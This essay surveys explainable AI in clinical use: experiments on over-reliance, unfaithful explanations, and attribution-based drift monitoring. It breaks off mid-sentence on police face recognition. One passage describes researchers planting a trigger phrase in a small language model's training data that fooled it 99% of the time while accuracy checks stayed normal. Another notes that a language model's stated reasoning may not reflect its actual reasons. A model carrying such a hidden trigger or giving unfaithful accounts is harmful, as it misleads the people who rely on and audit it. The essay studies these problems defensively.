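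Each clinician made nine judgements with biased models, so a loss of 11.3 points amounts to about one extra error per person. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of that loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have recovered more than half of it or slightly added to it. But they helped about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased ones. If many clinicians had recognised the fault, the gain with the biased models should have been much larger.

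Accuracy fell mostly because specificity fell, according to The Hospitalist, meaning clinicians accepted diagnoses their patients did not have. To avoid this, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, see that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction was worthless and return to their own judgement. A clinician who missed any of these steps would still rely on the prediction. The participants were also generalists, and imaging specialists might have read the maps better.

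### Higher accuracy without better error-spotting

Other experiments report that explanations make doctors more accurate, which seems to contradict this result. It need not. On a yes-or-no question, the accuracy of a doctor with an AI model is

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

where a is the share of cases in which the model is right, F the share of its correct outputs that the doctor follows, and R the share of its wrong outputs that the doctor overrules. If the model is right 90% of the time, F counts nine times as much as R. An explanation that merely makes doctors more compliant will then raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer errors. In an extreme case, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covered only cases in which the advice was correct, so its results contain no information about R.

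In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% without help and 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis. Adding an explanation raised it to 73.2%, but this increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). Yet explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without an explanation and 68% with one, but this increase was not significant either.

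A poor explanation is unlikely to be the cause here. The system listed the recognised signs of melanoma it detected, outlined each one on the image, and diagnosed melanoma only if it had found at least two. Clinicians therefore saw the actual reasons for the diagnosis, though not how the network detected each sign.

A more recent experiment tested explanations in words instead of pictures. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases. Some radiologists worked alone. The others saw the output of GPT-4, an older language model, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence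 interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give little support to this. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning behind it, and in 25% to 31% when they saw almost none. With the list of five, they did so in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a long list looks complete. The quality of the reasoning also hardly mattered when the diagnosis was correct, since radiologists followed it in 91% of cases if the reasoning was sound and in 94% if it was faulty.

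Part of the benefit also came from better advice, as GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which the advice could make the most difference, and a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured reasoning. The format may well help, but the experiment does not show that it helps doctors catch mistakes.

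*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that kept a model's recommended insulin doses but falsified the explanation. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not significant, but confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

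In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the reasons so that each contribution was attached to the wrong fact about the patient. The AI became less helpful and sometimes harmful, especially for the four junior doctors. Ten cases and eight doctors are a very small sample. The researchers also measured benefit by combining accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who noticed that the reasons made no sense and sensibly became less confident could score as badly as one who believed them.

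### Heat maps that inspectors could check

The best results for heat maps come from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to find faulty circuit boards in 200 photographs. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score, and a random half also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% without the heat map and 96.3% with it. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

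The same researchers then asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heat map raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without it, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms on healthy lungs.

| | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: correct outputs followed (F) | 93.5% | 98.6% |
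| Factory workers: wrong outputs overruled (R) | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: correct outputs followed (F) | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong outputs overruled (R) | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers improved on both counts, but radiologists followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. With a = 0.9, the formula still gives the radiologists a higher overall accuracy with the heat map (79%) than with the score alone (71%). If F and R stayed the same, heat maps would lower accuracy only where the AI was right in fewer than about 42% of cases. An AI is rarely that inaccurate across a whole hospital, but it could be for one group of patients, such as people over 80 without pneumonia who are assessed by the age model. The estimates of R are also uncertain because the AI was wrong on only about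 five images in each experiment.

The task is a better explanation than expertise for why the factory workers did so well. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people online, the heat map still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the professionals. A heat map of a circuit board marks a spot where a component may be missing, and the worker can compare that spot with the reference picture. A possible lesion is harder to confirm by eye, and doctors often cannot tell from an X-ray alone what caused a patient's respiratory failure.

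The two studies also involved different kinds of error. The factory's AI was a good model that made occasional mistakes, so most of its heat maps were useful and people had reason to look at them. Jabbour's participants saw models that relied on the wrong information, and they had to reject the prediction rather than check one area of an image. Senoner and colleagues also suggest that experiments mixing sound and biased explanations may show small gains because the biased ones lower trust in all of them.

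A wider survey of the evidence gives more weight to the pessimistic results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Trust improved in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of the 34 that measured them. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two of these reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that reported harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones.

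Both favourable studies used explanations that make clinicians compare evidence or cases. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. But they involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of all the studies as having a high risk of bias. They also describe a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance. This experiment was outside their main sample because people had designed the explanations by hand.

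The wording of advice may matter as much as the reasons given for it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) had 438 clinicians read summaries of calls about mental health crises and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without AI, the caller's race and religion made no significant difference to their choices. When a biased model recommended an action, the odds that clinicians would call the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, these disparities disappeared. Clinicians still responded to flags from an unbiased model.

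### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

Jabbour's heat maps pointed to what the age model used, and clinicians were misled anyway. An unfaithful explanation is a different danger, because even a careful reader may have no way to detect it. The insulin study shows how one could arise from good intentions. He and colleagues calculated each explanation by minimising the sum of two terms:

mismatch with the dose model + Σ λₖ × violation of medical rule k

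The first term is small when the explanation reproduces how the recommended dose changes with the inputs. The second penalises explanations that conflict with medical knowledge, and λₖ sets the weight of each rule. After the researchers added the rules, experts judged 74% of the listed reasons fully correct, up from 53%. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the dose model. An explanation that minimises both terms together can never match the model better than one that minimises the first term alone, and it will often match it worse.

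In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 to 3 units and their blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the rules in place, the explanation showed the combination raising the dose. The rules may have corrected an estimation error in the explanation, or, if the model did lower the dose for this reason, hidden a dangerous fault from doctors who could have caught it. Expert approval cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because experts assess whether the reasons are medically sound, not whether the model used them.

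Tests of faithfulness have to involve the model. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that a heat map marked as important and measured how much the model's score changed. Suppose the score for melanoma is 0.90. If scrambling the marked region lowers it to 0.40, but scrambling an unmarked region of the same size lowers it only to 0.88, the map has marked something the model uses. If scrambling either region lowers it to 0.85, the map is uninformative. However, the score may also change simply because a scrambled image looks unlike anything in the training data.

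Another test keeps the same image but replaces the numbers the network learned in training with random ones. The network can then no longer detect pneumonia, so a faithful heat map should change drastically. A method that mainly traces edges would fail this test because its map would still outline the lungs. Such a map can convince a doctor even though it contains almost no information about the model.

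Passing these tests establishes which region of the image the model used, but not which feature in that region. Chanda and colleagues describe a dermatologist who finds a real sign of melanoma inside the highlighted region and assumes that the AI used it. The AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in the same place. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites research showing that a language model's step-by-step account may also fail to give the actual reasons for its answer.

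### The argument that explanation is a false hope

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods cannot support decisions about individual patients. They called the expectation that these methods could do so "a false hope", a phrase Atf and Lewis quote. Ghassemi, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also co-wrote the study of crisis calls.

A doctor treating a patient needs to know whether the model's output is right for that patient. A heat map shows a location, but the doctor has to supply the reason it matters, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one already expects. The explanation may also be wrong, and nobody knows how often it is wrong for similar patients, so the doctor has two unverified outputs instead of one. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital that built the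 model, because it measures how often the model is right.

Chanda and colleagues accept the need for validation but reply that doctors also need reasons for trust that they can examine in each case. Their own results only weakly support this. Clinicians trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, but they trusted it equally whether it reported high or low certainty. More generally, Atf and Lewis found a weak correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. It was about 0.2, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

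The factory experiment supports a better reply, which is that an explanation can improve individual decisions when it points to something people can verify for themselves. But this is a narrow exception, because the worker checks the circuit board and not the model's reasoning. A heat map that misrepresented how the model found the defect would be just as useful if it pointed to the right spot.

Another objection to relying on validation instead of explanation is that validation measures average performance on past patients, which can be out of date or wrong for a particular hospital, as users of Epic's sepsis models found. Ghassemi's position is therefore convincing only if validation continues after release. The position also allows for explanations outside the consultation. A clinician in Jabbour's experiment saw three cases from biased models, but a developer who looked at several hundred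 heat maps would repeatedly see bone highlighted. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find such biases before release.

### Months of real use

None of these experiments followed doctors long enough to show what happens once a model becomes routine. Ud Din and colleagues found no study of whether clinicians, over time, learn when to trust a model, tire of explanations or lose skill. Only four of the 51 studies took place during real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps for chest X-rays during the covid pandemic and did not change their diagnoses.

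With longer use, doctors might catch more or fewer of a model's faults than they did in Jabbour's experiment. Half of the AI predictions in the experiment came from biased models. If a fault affects only one patient in 50, a doctor who has seen 49 sensible heat maps may not look closely at the next. But a doctor who works with the age model for three months might notice that it predicts pneumonia in every 80-year-old, which three cases are too few to show. Doctors in practice can also order another test or ask a colleague, which may catch errors that would count as final in a survey.

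A hospital could measure over-reliance by asking doctors to record a diagnosis for a random sample of patients before they see the model's output. Comparing this first diagnosis with the doctor's final one and the patient's outcome would give the hospital its own values of F and R. R would take longer to estimate, because a good model makes few errors and doctors may not discover some of them for months.

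## Using explanations to detect drift

Few of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment seem to have recognised a faulty model from a handful of heat maps. Thousands of explanations together are more informative because they show what a model usually relies on. Monitoring software can compute feature attributions for every case a model scores, compare recent attributions with those from before release, and raise an alarm if they differ. Most versions of this technique need no labels, so a hospital could use it even if it learns the true outcomes late or never.

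### How the monitoring works

For example, fever might have a weight of 0.8 in a simple sepsis score, so a patient with fever gets 0.8 points for it and any other patient gets none. The monitoring takes five steps.

1. Before release, the hospital runs the model on a reference sample that was not part of its training data and stores the attributions. If 10% of these patients have fever, fever contributes 0.08 points on average.
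2. After release, the hospital computes attributions for each new batch of patients, with the same model and the same reference population. If 40% of patients now have fever, its average contribution is 0.32.
3. A statistical test compares the two sets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is 30 percentage points, because 90% of the old contributions are zero but only 60% of the new ones.
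4. The software raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a preset limit. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a gap of about 6 points is significant at the usual 5% level.
5. Staff look up which features' attributions moved most. In this example it is fever.

Shapley values subtract the reference average, so fever's mean share would rise from 0 to 0.24 instead of from 0.08 to 0.32, which is the same increase.

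Statistical significance is a poor alarm threshold for a busy system. With 50,000 cases on each side, a gap of 0.9 points is significant but may be too small to matter. If the software tested each of a model's 2,000 features separately at the 5% level, it would also raise up to 100 false alarms at each check. A hospital therefore needs to set a minimum size of change and correct for the number of tests.

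### Faults in a model of surgery times

The idea of monitoring a model through its attributions comes from a study of operating-room schedules. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) built a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room. Their data covered 147,000 procedures, each described by 2,185 features, at two large hospitals between 2012 and 2016. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three years as if it were in use.

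Their method attributes the model's error, rather than its prediction, to its features. Suppose the model predicts 100 minutes when it does not know the type of procedure, and 180 minutes when it knows the procedure is a certain heart operation. If the operation takes 180 minutes, knowing its type reduces the squared error from 6,400 to zero, so this feature's share of the error is −6,400. If surgeons later finish in 130 minutes, knowing the type increases the squared error from 900 to 2,500, so the feature's share is +1,600. The feature's share of the prediction is +80 minutes in both cases.

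The researchers planted one fault themselves by swapping the names of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the error share for room 6 changed from negative to positive, which means the feature had begun to make predictions worse. The researchers point out that checking the inputs would not reveal a swap between two equally busy rooms either.

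The same plots showed two real problems. Soon after the simulated release, the error share for general anaesthesia rose sharply and then fell back. At one hospital, a broken link in the records software had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures, and nobody had noticed while cleaning the data. The second problem involved atrial fibrillation ablation, which treats an irregular heartbeat by destroying small areas of heart tissue. The operation took less time after the hospital adopted faster catheters and hired specialised technicians. The feature marking this operation became less and less useful, and by the end it was increasing the model's error.

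The change in ablation times was concept drift, since the same procedure now meant a shorter stay in the operating room. Lundberg and colleagues found it by comparing the predictions with actual durations, which a hospital knows within hours. The plot showed only which feature to investigate, and the researchers had to go back to the hospital to find out why it had changed. They present three examples and give no rate of false alarms across the other features, so the study shows that the method can find faults but not how much staff time it would take.

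### Emergency admissions during the pandemic

Most later work attributes the prediction instead of the error, so it does not need outcomes. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. They used 82,402 attendances at Southampton General Hospital between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained the model on 40,309 of them and tested it on 37,367 later attendances from before the first lockdown and 4,726 from the weeks after it began.

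AUROC fell from 0.856 (95% confidence interval 0.852 to 0.859) to 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837). Average precision, which summarises how many alerts are correct across thresholds, rose over the same period even though the model had not improved. It rose because a larger share of patients needed admission, so more of the model's positive predictions were correct.

The researchers averaged each feature's Shapley values by week. The values had grown overall because admissions had become more common, so the researchers took absolute values and scaled them to add up to one for each patient. Breathing rate, means of arrival and a detailed triage note called the discriminator gained importance. The general complaint on arrival and the number of existing illnesses lost importance.

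These changes reflected what had happened in the department. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, so a larger share of patients arrived by ambulance. The records system at first had no category for covid, and staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" while recording specific signs, such as low oxygen, in the discriminator. When the hospital later added a covid category, it was absent from the model's training data, and the model would have treated it as missing information.

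Attributions began to change in March 2020, before AUROC had measurably fallen, which suggests they could have given a few weeks' warning. The evidence for this is weak because Duckworth and colleagues chose which features to display after the fact and set no alarm limit in advance. Simple counts would also have given a warning, since the number of attendances and the share of patients with recorded vital signs had changed sharply too. Breathing rate gained importance in December 2019, which the researchers link to the flu season. They suggest that hospitals could use such changes to detect outbreaks, but one winter is little evidence, and a feature can also gain importance because staff record it more often.

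They also propose a way to recognise concept drift. If accuracy falls while attributions stay the same, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This is a sensible clue, but it requires known outcomes, and the scaled averages can hide a change in the inputs. For example, if every feature's share doubles, the scaled values do not change. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot formally detect concept drift.

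### Explanation shift

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of tracking into a formal test. They define explanation shift as the distance between the distributions of a model's attributions on earlier data and on new data. To measure it, they label each set of attributions "old" or "new" and train a second model to tell them apart. An AUROC close to 0.5 means the second model detects no change in the attributions. In the fever example, it would reach 0.65. The second model is linear, so its weights show which features' attributions changed.

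Monitoring attributions rather than raw inputs avoids false alarms from features that the model ignores, because their Shapley values are always zero. For example, a monitor of inputs may raise an alarm when a hospital starts using a new format for patient numbers, even if the model ignores them.

Attributions can also reveal changes that separate checks of each input miss. In one simulation, two inputs were independent in 50,000 cases and had a correlation of 0.2 in another 50,000. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each input found no significant difference between the two samples (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60). A model was trained to predict an outcome that depended on the product of the inputs, and the same test on its attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

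If a model has learned the product of two inputs exactly and both inputs average zero, each input's Shapley value is half the product. The correlation between the inputs raises each average Shapley value from 0 to 0.1, but it also raises the model's average output from 0 to 0.2, so a hospital that monitored only the outputs would have detected the change as well.

Attributions contain at least as much information as outputs. Shapley values add up to the output minus a fixed baseline, so if the distribution of outputs changes, the distribution of attributions must change too. The distribution of attributions can also change when the distribution of outputs does not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the outputs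 have the same distribution as before, but the distribution of each input's attributions changes.

In that example the true outcome is also the sum of the inputs, apart from random noise, so the model is as accurate after the swap as before. An alarm would correctly signal the change but would not help anyone worried about accuracy. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing theorems which show that it is impossible in general to predict a fall in accuracy without labels. They offer their method as a source of hints about how new data interact with a model.

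### Malware from unfamiliar families

In computer security, drift is often deliberate, because attackers change their programs to avoid detection. A classifier trained on harmless programs and two families of malware, A and B, can assign only three labels. All three are wrong for a program from a new family, C, but the classifier may still assign one of them with high confidence.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, designed a system to detect programs that don't resemble any known family. A separate neural network, trained on the labelled samples, learns a measure of distance that places members of the same family close together and different families far apart. The system flags any program that is far from every known family and identifies the features that make it different. An analyst can then decide what the program is and add it to the training data. The researchers applied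 the system to malware and network intrusions, and report that it detected unfamiliar samples effectively.

CADE explains the alarm rather than the classifier's answer. The monitors in the hospital studies measure attributions, whereas CADE measures distance and then explains it. The explanation helps an analyst who has to label a strange program quickly. But the distance network is separate from the classifier, so it may flag differences that have no effect on the classifier's answer.

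Yang and colleagues call this problem concept drift, by which they mean the appearance of families the classifier has not seen before. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* instead uses the term for the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance. Under the stricter definition, in which only P(Y|X) changes, a new malware family is not pure concept drift, because its programs also look different from the old ones, and this difference makes the family detectable. But if attackers start using a legitimate remote-access tool to break into networks, the program stays the same, so its distance from the harmless samples does not change.

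### Why attributions miss pure concept drift

This limit applies to every monitor that attributes predictions, and the proof is short. Let φ(x) be the attributions of a fixed model for the input x, computed with a fixed reference population. The true outcome Y does not appear anywhere in the calculation. For any set of values A, the share of live cases whose attributions fall in A is

P(φ(X) ∈ A)

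which depends only on P(X), the distribution of the inputs. In pure concept drift P(X) stays the same, so the distribution of attributions stays the same too, however much P(Y|X) has changed. An alarm based on attributions will then sound exactly as often as it would if nothing had happened.

Adding checks of raw inputs or scores does not help, because they also cannot detect a change in how the outcome Y relates to the inputs. The method of Lundberg and colleagues can detect such a change because it explains the model's error, which depends on Y.

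Estimating accuracy without labels fails for the same reason. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) describes a common method, confidence-based performance estimation, which assumes that the model's predicted probabilities are correct. If 100 patients set off an alert and each has a predicted risk of 40%, the method estimates that 40 of the alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 40%. This can work well if the sample is large and the model is still calibrated, but concept drift destroys calibration.

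To see both failures together, suppose the hospital's score implies a 40% risk of sepsis for patients with fever and 2% for everyone else, and that fever triggers an alert.

| | Patients with fever | Mean contribution of fever | Attribution alarm | Estimated positive predictive value | Actual positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 10% | 0.08 | No | 40% | 40% |
| Fever more common, same risk | 40% | 0.32 | Yes | 40% | 40% |
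| Fever more common, lower risk | 40% | 0.32 | Yes | 40% | 10% |
| Fever equally common, lower risk | 10% | 0.08 | No | 40% | 10% |

The second row could be a wave of serious bacterial infections and the third a wave of flu. The attributions are identical in both, so the hospital cannot tell from the alarm whether fever still indicates sepsis. In the last row there is no alarm, although the number of correct alerts has fallen to a quarter of what it was. The estimate stays at 40% throughout because it depends only on the scores.

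Prevalence shift can also make the estimate wrong, because an unadjusted model keeps returning its old probabilities. Detecting the error requires outcomes, though those from a random sample of patients may be enough.

### Whether attributions move before a model fails

Attributions could still be useful if they changed before accuracy fell. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested this on models that classify graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as accounts connected by payments. They used conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. They counted a model as failing when its sets contained the correct answer less often than that.

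A change in explanations is expected to give early warning of failure only if the model has a fallback. Suppose the model can recognise a suspicious network from either pattern A or pattern B. If A gradually disappears, the model still gives correct answers by relying on B, but its attributions shift from A to B. This shift gives a warning before the model fails, which happens only once B disappears too. If both patterns disappear together, there is no time for a warning.

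The researchers simulated streams of graphs with 130 time steps and repeated each type of change 30 times with newly trained models. Their main measure tracks how much importance the model assigns to the kinds of links it originally relied on. After this measure failed in one scenario, they added another that tracks how the model distributes importance among kinds of links. The table shows the median number of steps between the alarm and the failure, with negative numbers for alarms that came after the failure.

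| Simulated change | Original measure | Both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Links in pattern A gradually thin out | 9 | 14.5 |
| Points in pattern A disappear | 13 | 13 |
| Points in A disappear while other traffic grows | 8 | 8 |
| Links in A move to new points | −14 | 8.5 |
| Both patterns collapse at once | −1 | 0 |

A test supports the fallback explanation. Before any drift, the researchers deleted pattern A and found that 18 of the 30 models still worked. When A's points later disappeared, the median alarm came 29 steps before the failure for those 18 models and 3.5 steps after it for the other 12. A developer could run this test before release, but would need to have labels and know which pattern is likely to disappear.

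The original measure raised no alarms in two further simulations of 30 runs each. The change in the first was harmless, but in the second the links in the background became denser and the model failed in every run. Attributions can therefore miss a harmful change, even a visible one, if it does not affect the parts of the input they track. The added measure detected the denser links in 29 runs.

Monitors of graph structure gave earlier warnings than attributions did. In the simulations, with every monitor set to avoid false alarms on harmless changes, a simple comparison of how many links each point has gave a median lead of 8 steps, while the original attribution measure gave 3. On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial drift, the attribution alarm came 27 steps before the failure, and two structural monitors gave alarms 30 and 32 steps before it. But the attribution measure raised no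 false alarms in 15 runs on stable data, while the structural monitors raised two and three. Its main advantage may be that staff have fewer false alarms to investigate.

The Bitcoin data also include a real event, the sudden closure of a darknet market. After the closure, the model missed many illicit transactions, and no label-free monitor gave a warning in any of 15 runs. Szandala and Raczkowski had expected this, because an abrupt change leaves the model no time to fall back on another pattern. They note that nobody has yet tested the method on gradual harm that arises naturally in such data. All their simulations changed the graphs themselves, so none contradicts the proof about pure concept drift.

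### When local and global explanations disagree

Zafar and colleagues argue that Shapley values can be misleadingly stable. They trained two types of tree-based model on five datasets, including COMPAS records and a survey of American household spending, and added random noise to the test data. They then used two methods to compare the most important features before and after adding the noise. The first averaged Shapley values, which explain individual predictions, over all cases. The second used a surrogate, a single decision tree trained to imitate the whole model.

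On the spending survey, one type of noise left the Shapley list of the top five features unchanged, while the surrogate's old and new lists had only two features in common. The researchers treat this as a shift that the Shapley values failed to detect. But the model's AUROC fell only from 0.870 to 0.8699, so someone monitoring accuracy would consider the change in the surrogate's list a false alarm.

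Their synthetic data provide better support, because noise reduced a model's AUROC from 0.947 to 0.846 while the top five features and their order stayed the same. But on crime data, a fall from 0.902 to 0.811 changed two of the top three features. Comparing lists of top features is also a crude test, because fever's average contribution could quadruple without changing its rank. Mougan and colleagues' test uses the full set of attributions, so it might detect changes that don't appear in a top-five list.

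Such a list can hide a large rise in false positives, as the COMPAS experiment shows. Adding noise to age and race increased the false positive rate, the share of people wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, from 38% to 70% in the group the researchers classed as protected and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age was not among the top five features by Shapley value before or after the noise was added. It was in the surrogate's top five before but not after, which might have prompted an auditor to look at it. Neither list measures false positives. Zafar and colleagues calculated those from the true outcomes, and they acknowledge that this would not be possible in a deployed system without labels.

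The paper describes the noise as covariate shift, but it also changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. After random errors are added to people's recorded ages, for example, a recorded age of 25 no longer carries the same risk, because some of those people are really 40. Such noise can make a model much less accurate even if its attributions hardly change.

Their proposed system combines both kinds of explanation with a check of the inputs and an estimate of accuracy, and flags the model for an audit if any of them changes. It did so in all 22 combinations of data, model and drift, including a credit model whose AUROC was 0.757 before and after. This is not yet evidence that the system works, because the researchers did not test it on data without drift, and a system that always raised an alarm would have had the same result. They acknowledge that it could cause alert fatigue.

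### Dividing a change in predictions among its causes

After an alarm, someone has to find the cause. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains a change in a model's average prediction by dividing it among changes in the make-up of the population. It again uses Shapley values, but the "players" are proportions, such as the share of patients with fever or the share of fever patients with low blood pressure.

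Suppose a decision tree predicts a 2% risk of sepsis for patients without fever, 30% for those with fever and normal blood pressure, and 80% for those with fever and low blood pressure. At first, 10% of patients have fever, and 20% of those have low blood pressure. Later, 40% have fever, and 10% of those have low blood pressure. The average predicted risk rises 9.4 percentage points, from 5.8% to 15.2%. To divide this increase between the two changes, the method calculates the average when only one proportion changes.

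| Share of patients with fever | Share of fever patients with low blood pressure | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Old (10%) | Old (20%) | 5.8% |
| New (40%) | Old (20%) | 17.2% |
| Old (10%) | New (10%) | 5.3% |
| New (40%) | New (10%) | 15.2% |

Averaged over the two possible orders, the changes contribute

Fever: ½ (17.2 − 5.8) + ½ (15.2 − 5.3) = +10.65 points

Low blood pressure: ½ (5.3 − 5.8) + ½ (15.2 − 17.2) = −1.25 points

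A hospital manager can see directly from this that predicted risk has risen because more patients have fever, and that it would have risen slightly more if low blood pressure were still as common among those patients as before.

For a single decision tree, the method accounts for the entire change. For a model made of many trees, it analyses each tree and keeps the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. In a breast cancer model with 100 trees, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% depending on the tree. For a neural network, the method builds a surrogate tree designed to keep the unexplained part small.

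Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 differences between American states and years in census data from 2014 to 2018. For every type of model, the method left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. When they adjusted the proportions one at a time, the average prediction moved almost exactly as the attributions implied, with a median correlation above 0.998.

These results are strong, but the task is narrower than finding errors. The method explains why the average prediction changed, whether or not the new predictions are correct. In the example, the hospital would get the same +10.65 points whether the extra fever came from flu or bacterial infections. The method can fully explain why a bank's approval rate has risen, but the bank still has to wait to see whether the new borrowers repay.

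### Different models with identical predictions

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that even perfect measurement of a model's predictions is not enough. Their proof compares two models that differ in a single weight. One ignores a feature v, and the other gives it a large weight W. In the test data, v is always zero, so both models return the same score for every case. Their accuracy, calibration and every other measure based on inputs, outputs and labels are therefore identical. If v equals 1 for some cases after release, the second model's scores jump and it starts to make errors. In the researchers' simulation, its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41.

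Such a feature could be a trigger planted by an attacker, or a sensor that activates only in an emergency. The researchers also planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a small language model. On clean data, the model's conformal sets contained the correct answer 88% to 90% of the time, the same as without the trigger. At the highest level of poisoning, adding the phrase to a message fooled the model 99% of the time.

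The proof is correct, but "explanation" here has an unusual meaning. It is how strongly the model's score would respond to a change in each input, which a linear model's weights give directly. Ordinary Shapley values would not reveal the fault in the test data. The Shapley value of v is W(v − v̄), where v̄ is the average of v, and both v and v̄ are zero, so the two models have identical attributions for every case. A certificate based on these attributions would therefore miss the fault, as accuracy does.

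After release, an attribution monitor can raise an alarm the first time v equals 1, because v's Shapley value then jumps from 0 to W. A simple check for previously unseen input values can do the same. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only what a developer can establish from data collected before the change.

The researchers' experiments on real text also show that explanations cannot replace checks on predictions. They trained a linear model to predict which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war would be widely forwarded. Between January and May 2026, the share of conformal sets containing the correct answer fell from 93% to 82%. The model's explanations hardly changed, because they were its weights, which do not change after training. The explanations became unstable when the researchers trained the model on only 300 messages instead of 4,000, but this problem barely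 showed in the conformal sets.

Shakhovska and colleagues also built a monitor that needs no labels and predicted errors on Reddit posts about climate up to six years ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It worked because errors increased as the language of the posts moved away from the training data. The monitor would have missed errors that arose because the same posts had started to attract different reactions.

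Many buyers of commercial systems lack access to the model's weights and so cannot inspect them. The researchers conclude that a buyer without this access cannot certify a model against a hidden weight before release. They suggest that vendors could either let outside evaluators inspect the model or deposit its weights with a third party.

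## Police face recognition in Britain and the United States

Police forces that use face recognition usually cannot inspect the model. In Britain they mainly buy software from private companies, including NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament. They can still test a product by submitting photographs of people whose identities they know and counting its errors, but for years few did.

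### From a photograph to a match

A neural network first converts a photograph of a face into a vector, a list of what may be several hundred numbers. In training, the network learns to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. To compare two faces, the software compares their vectors. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

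s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

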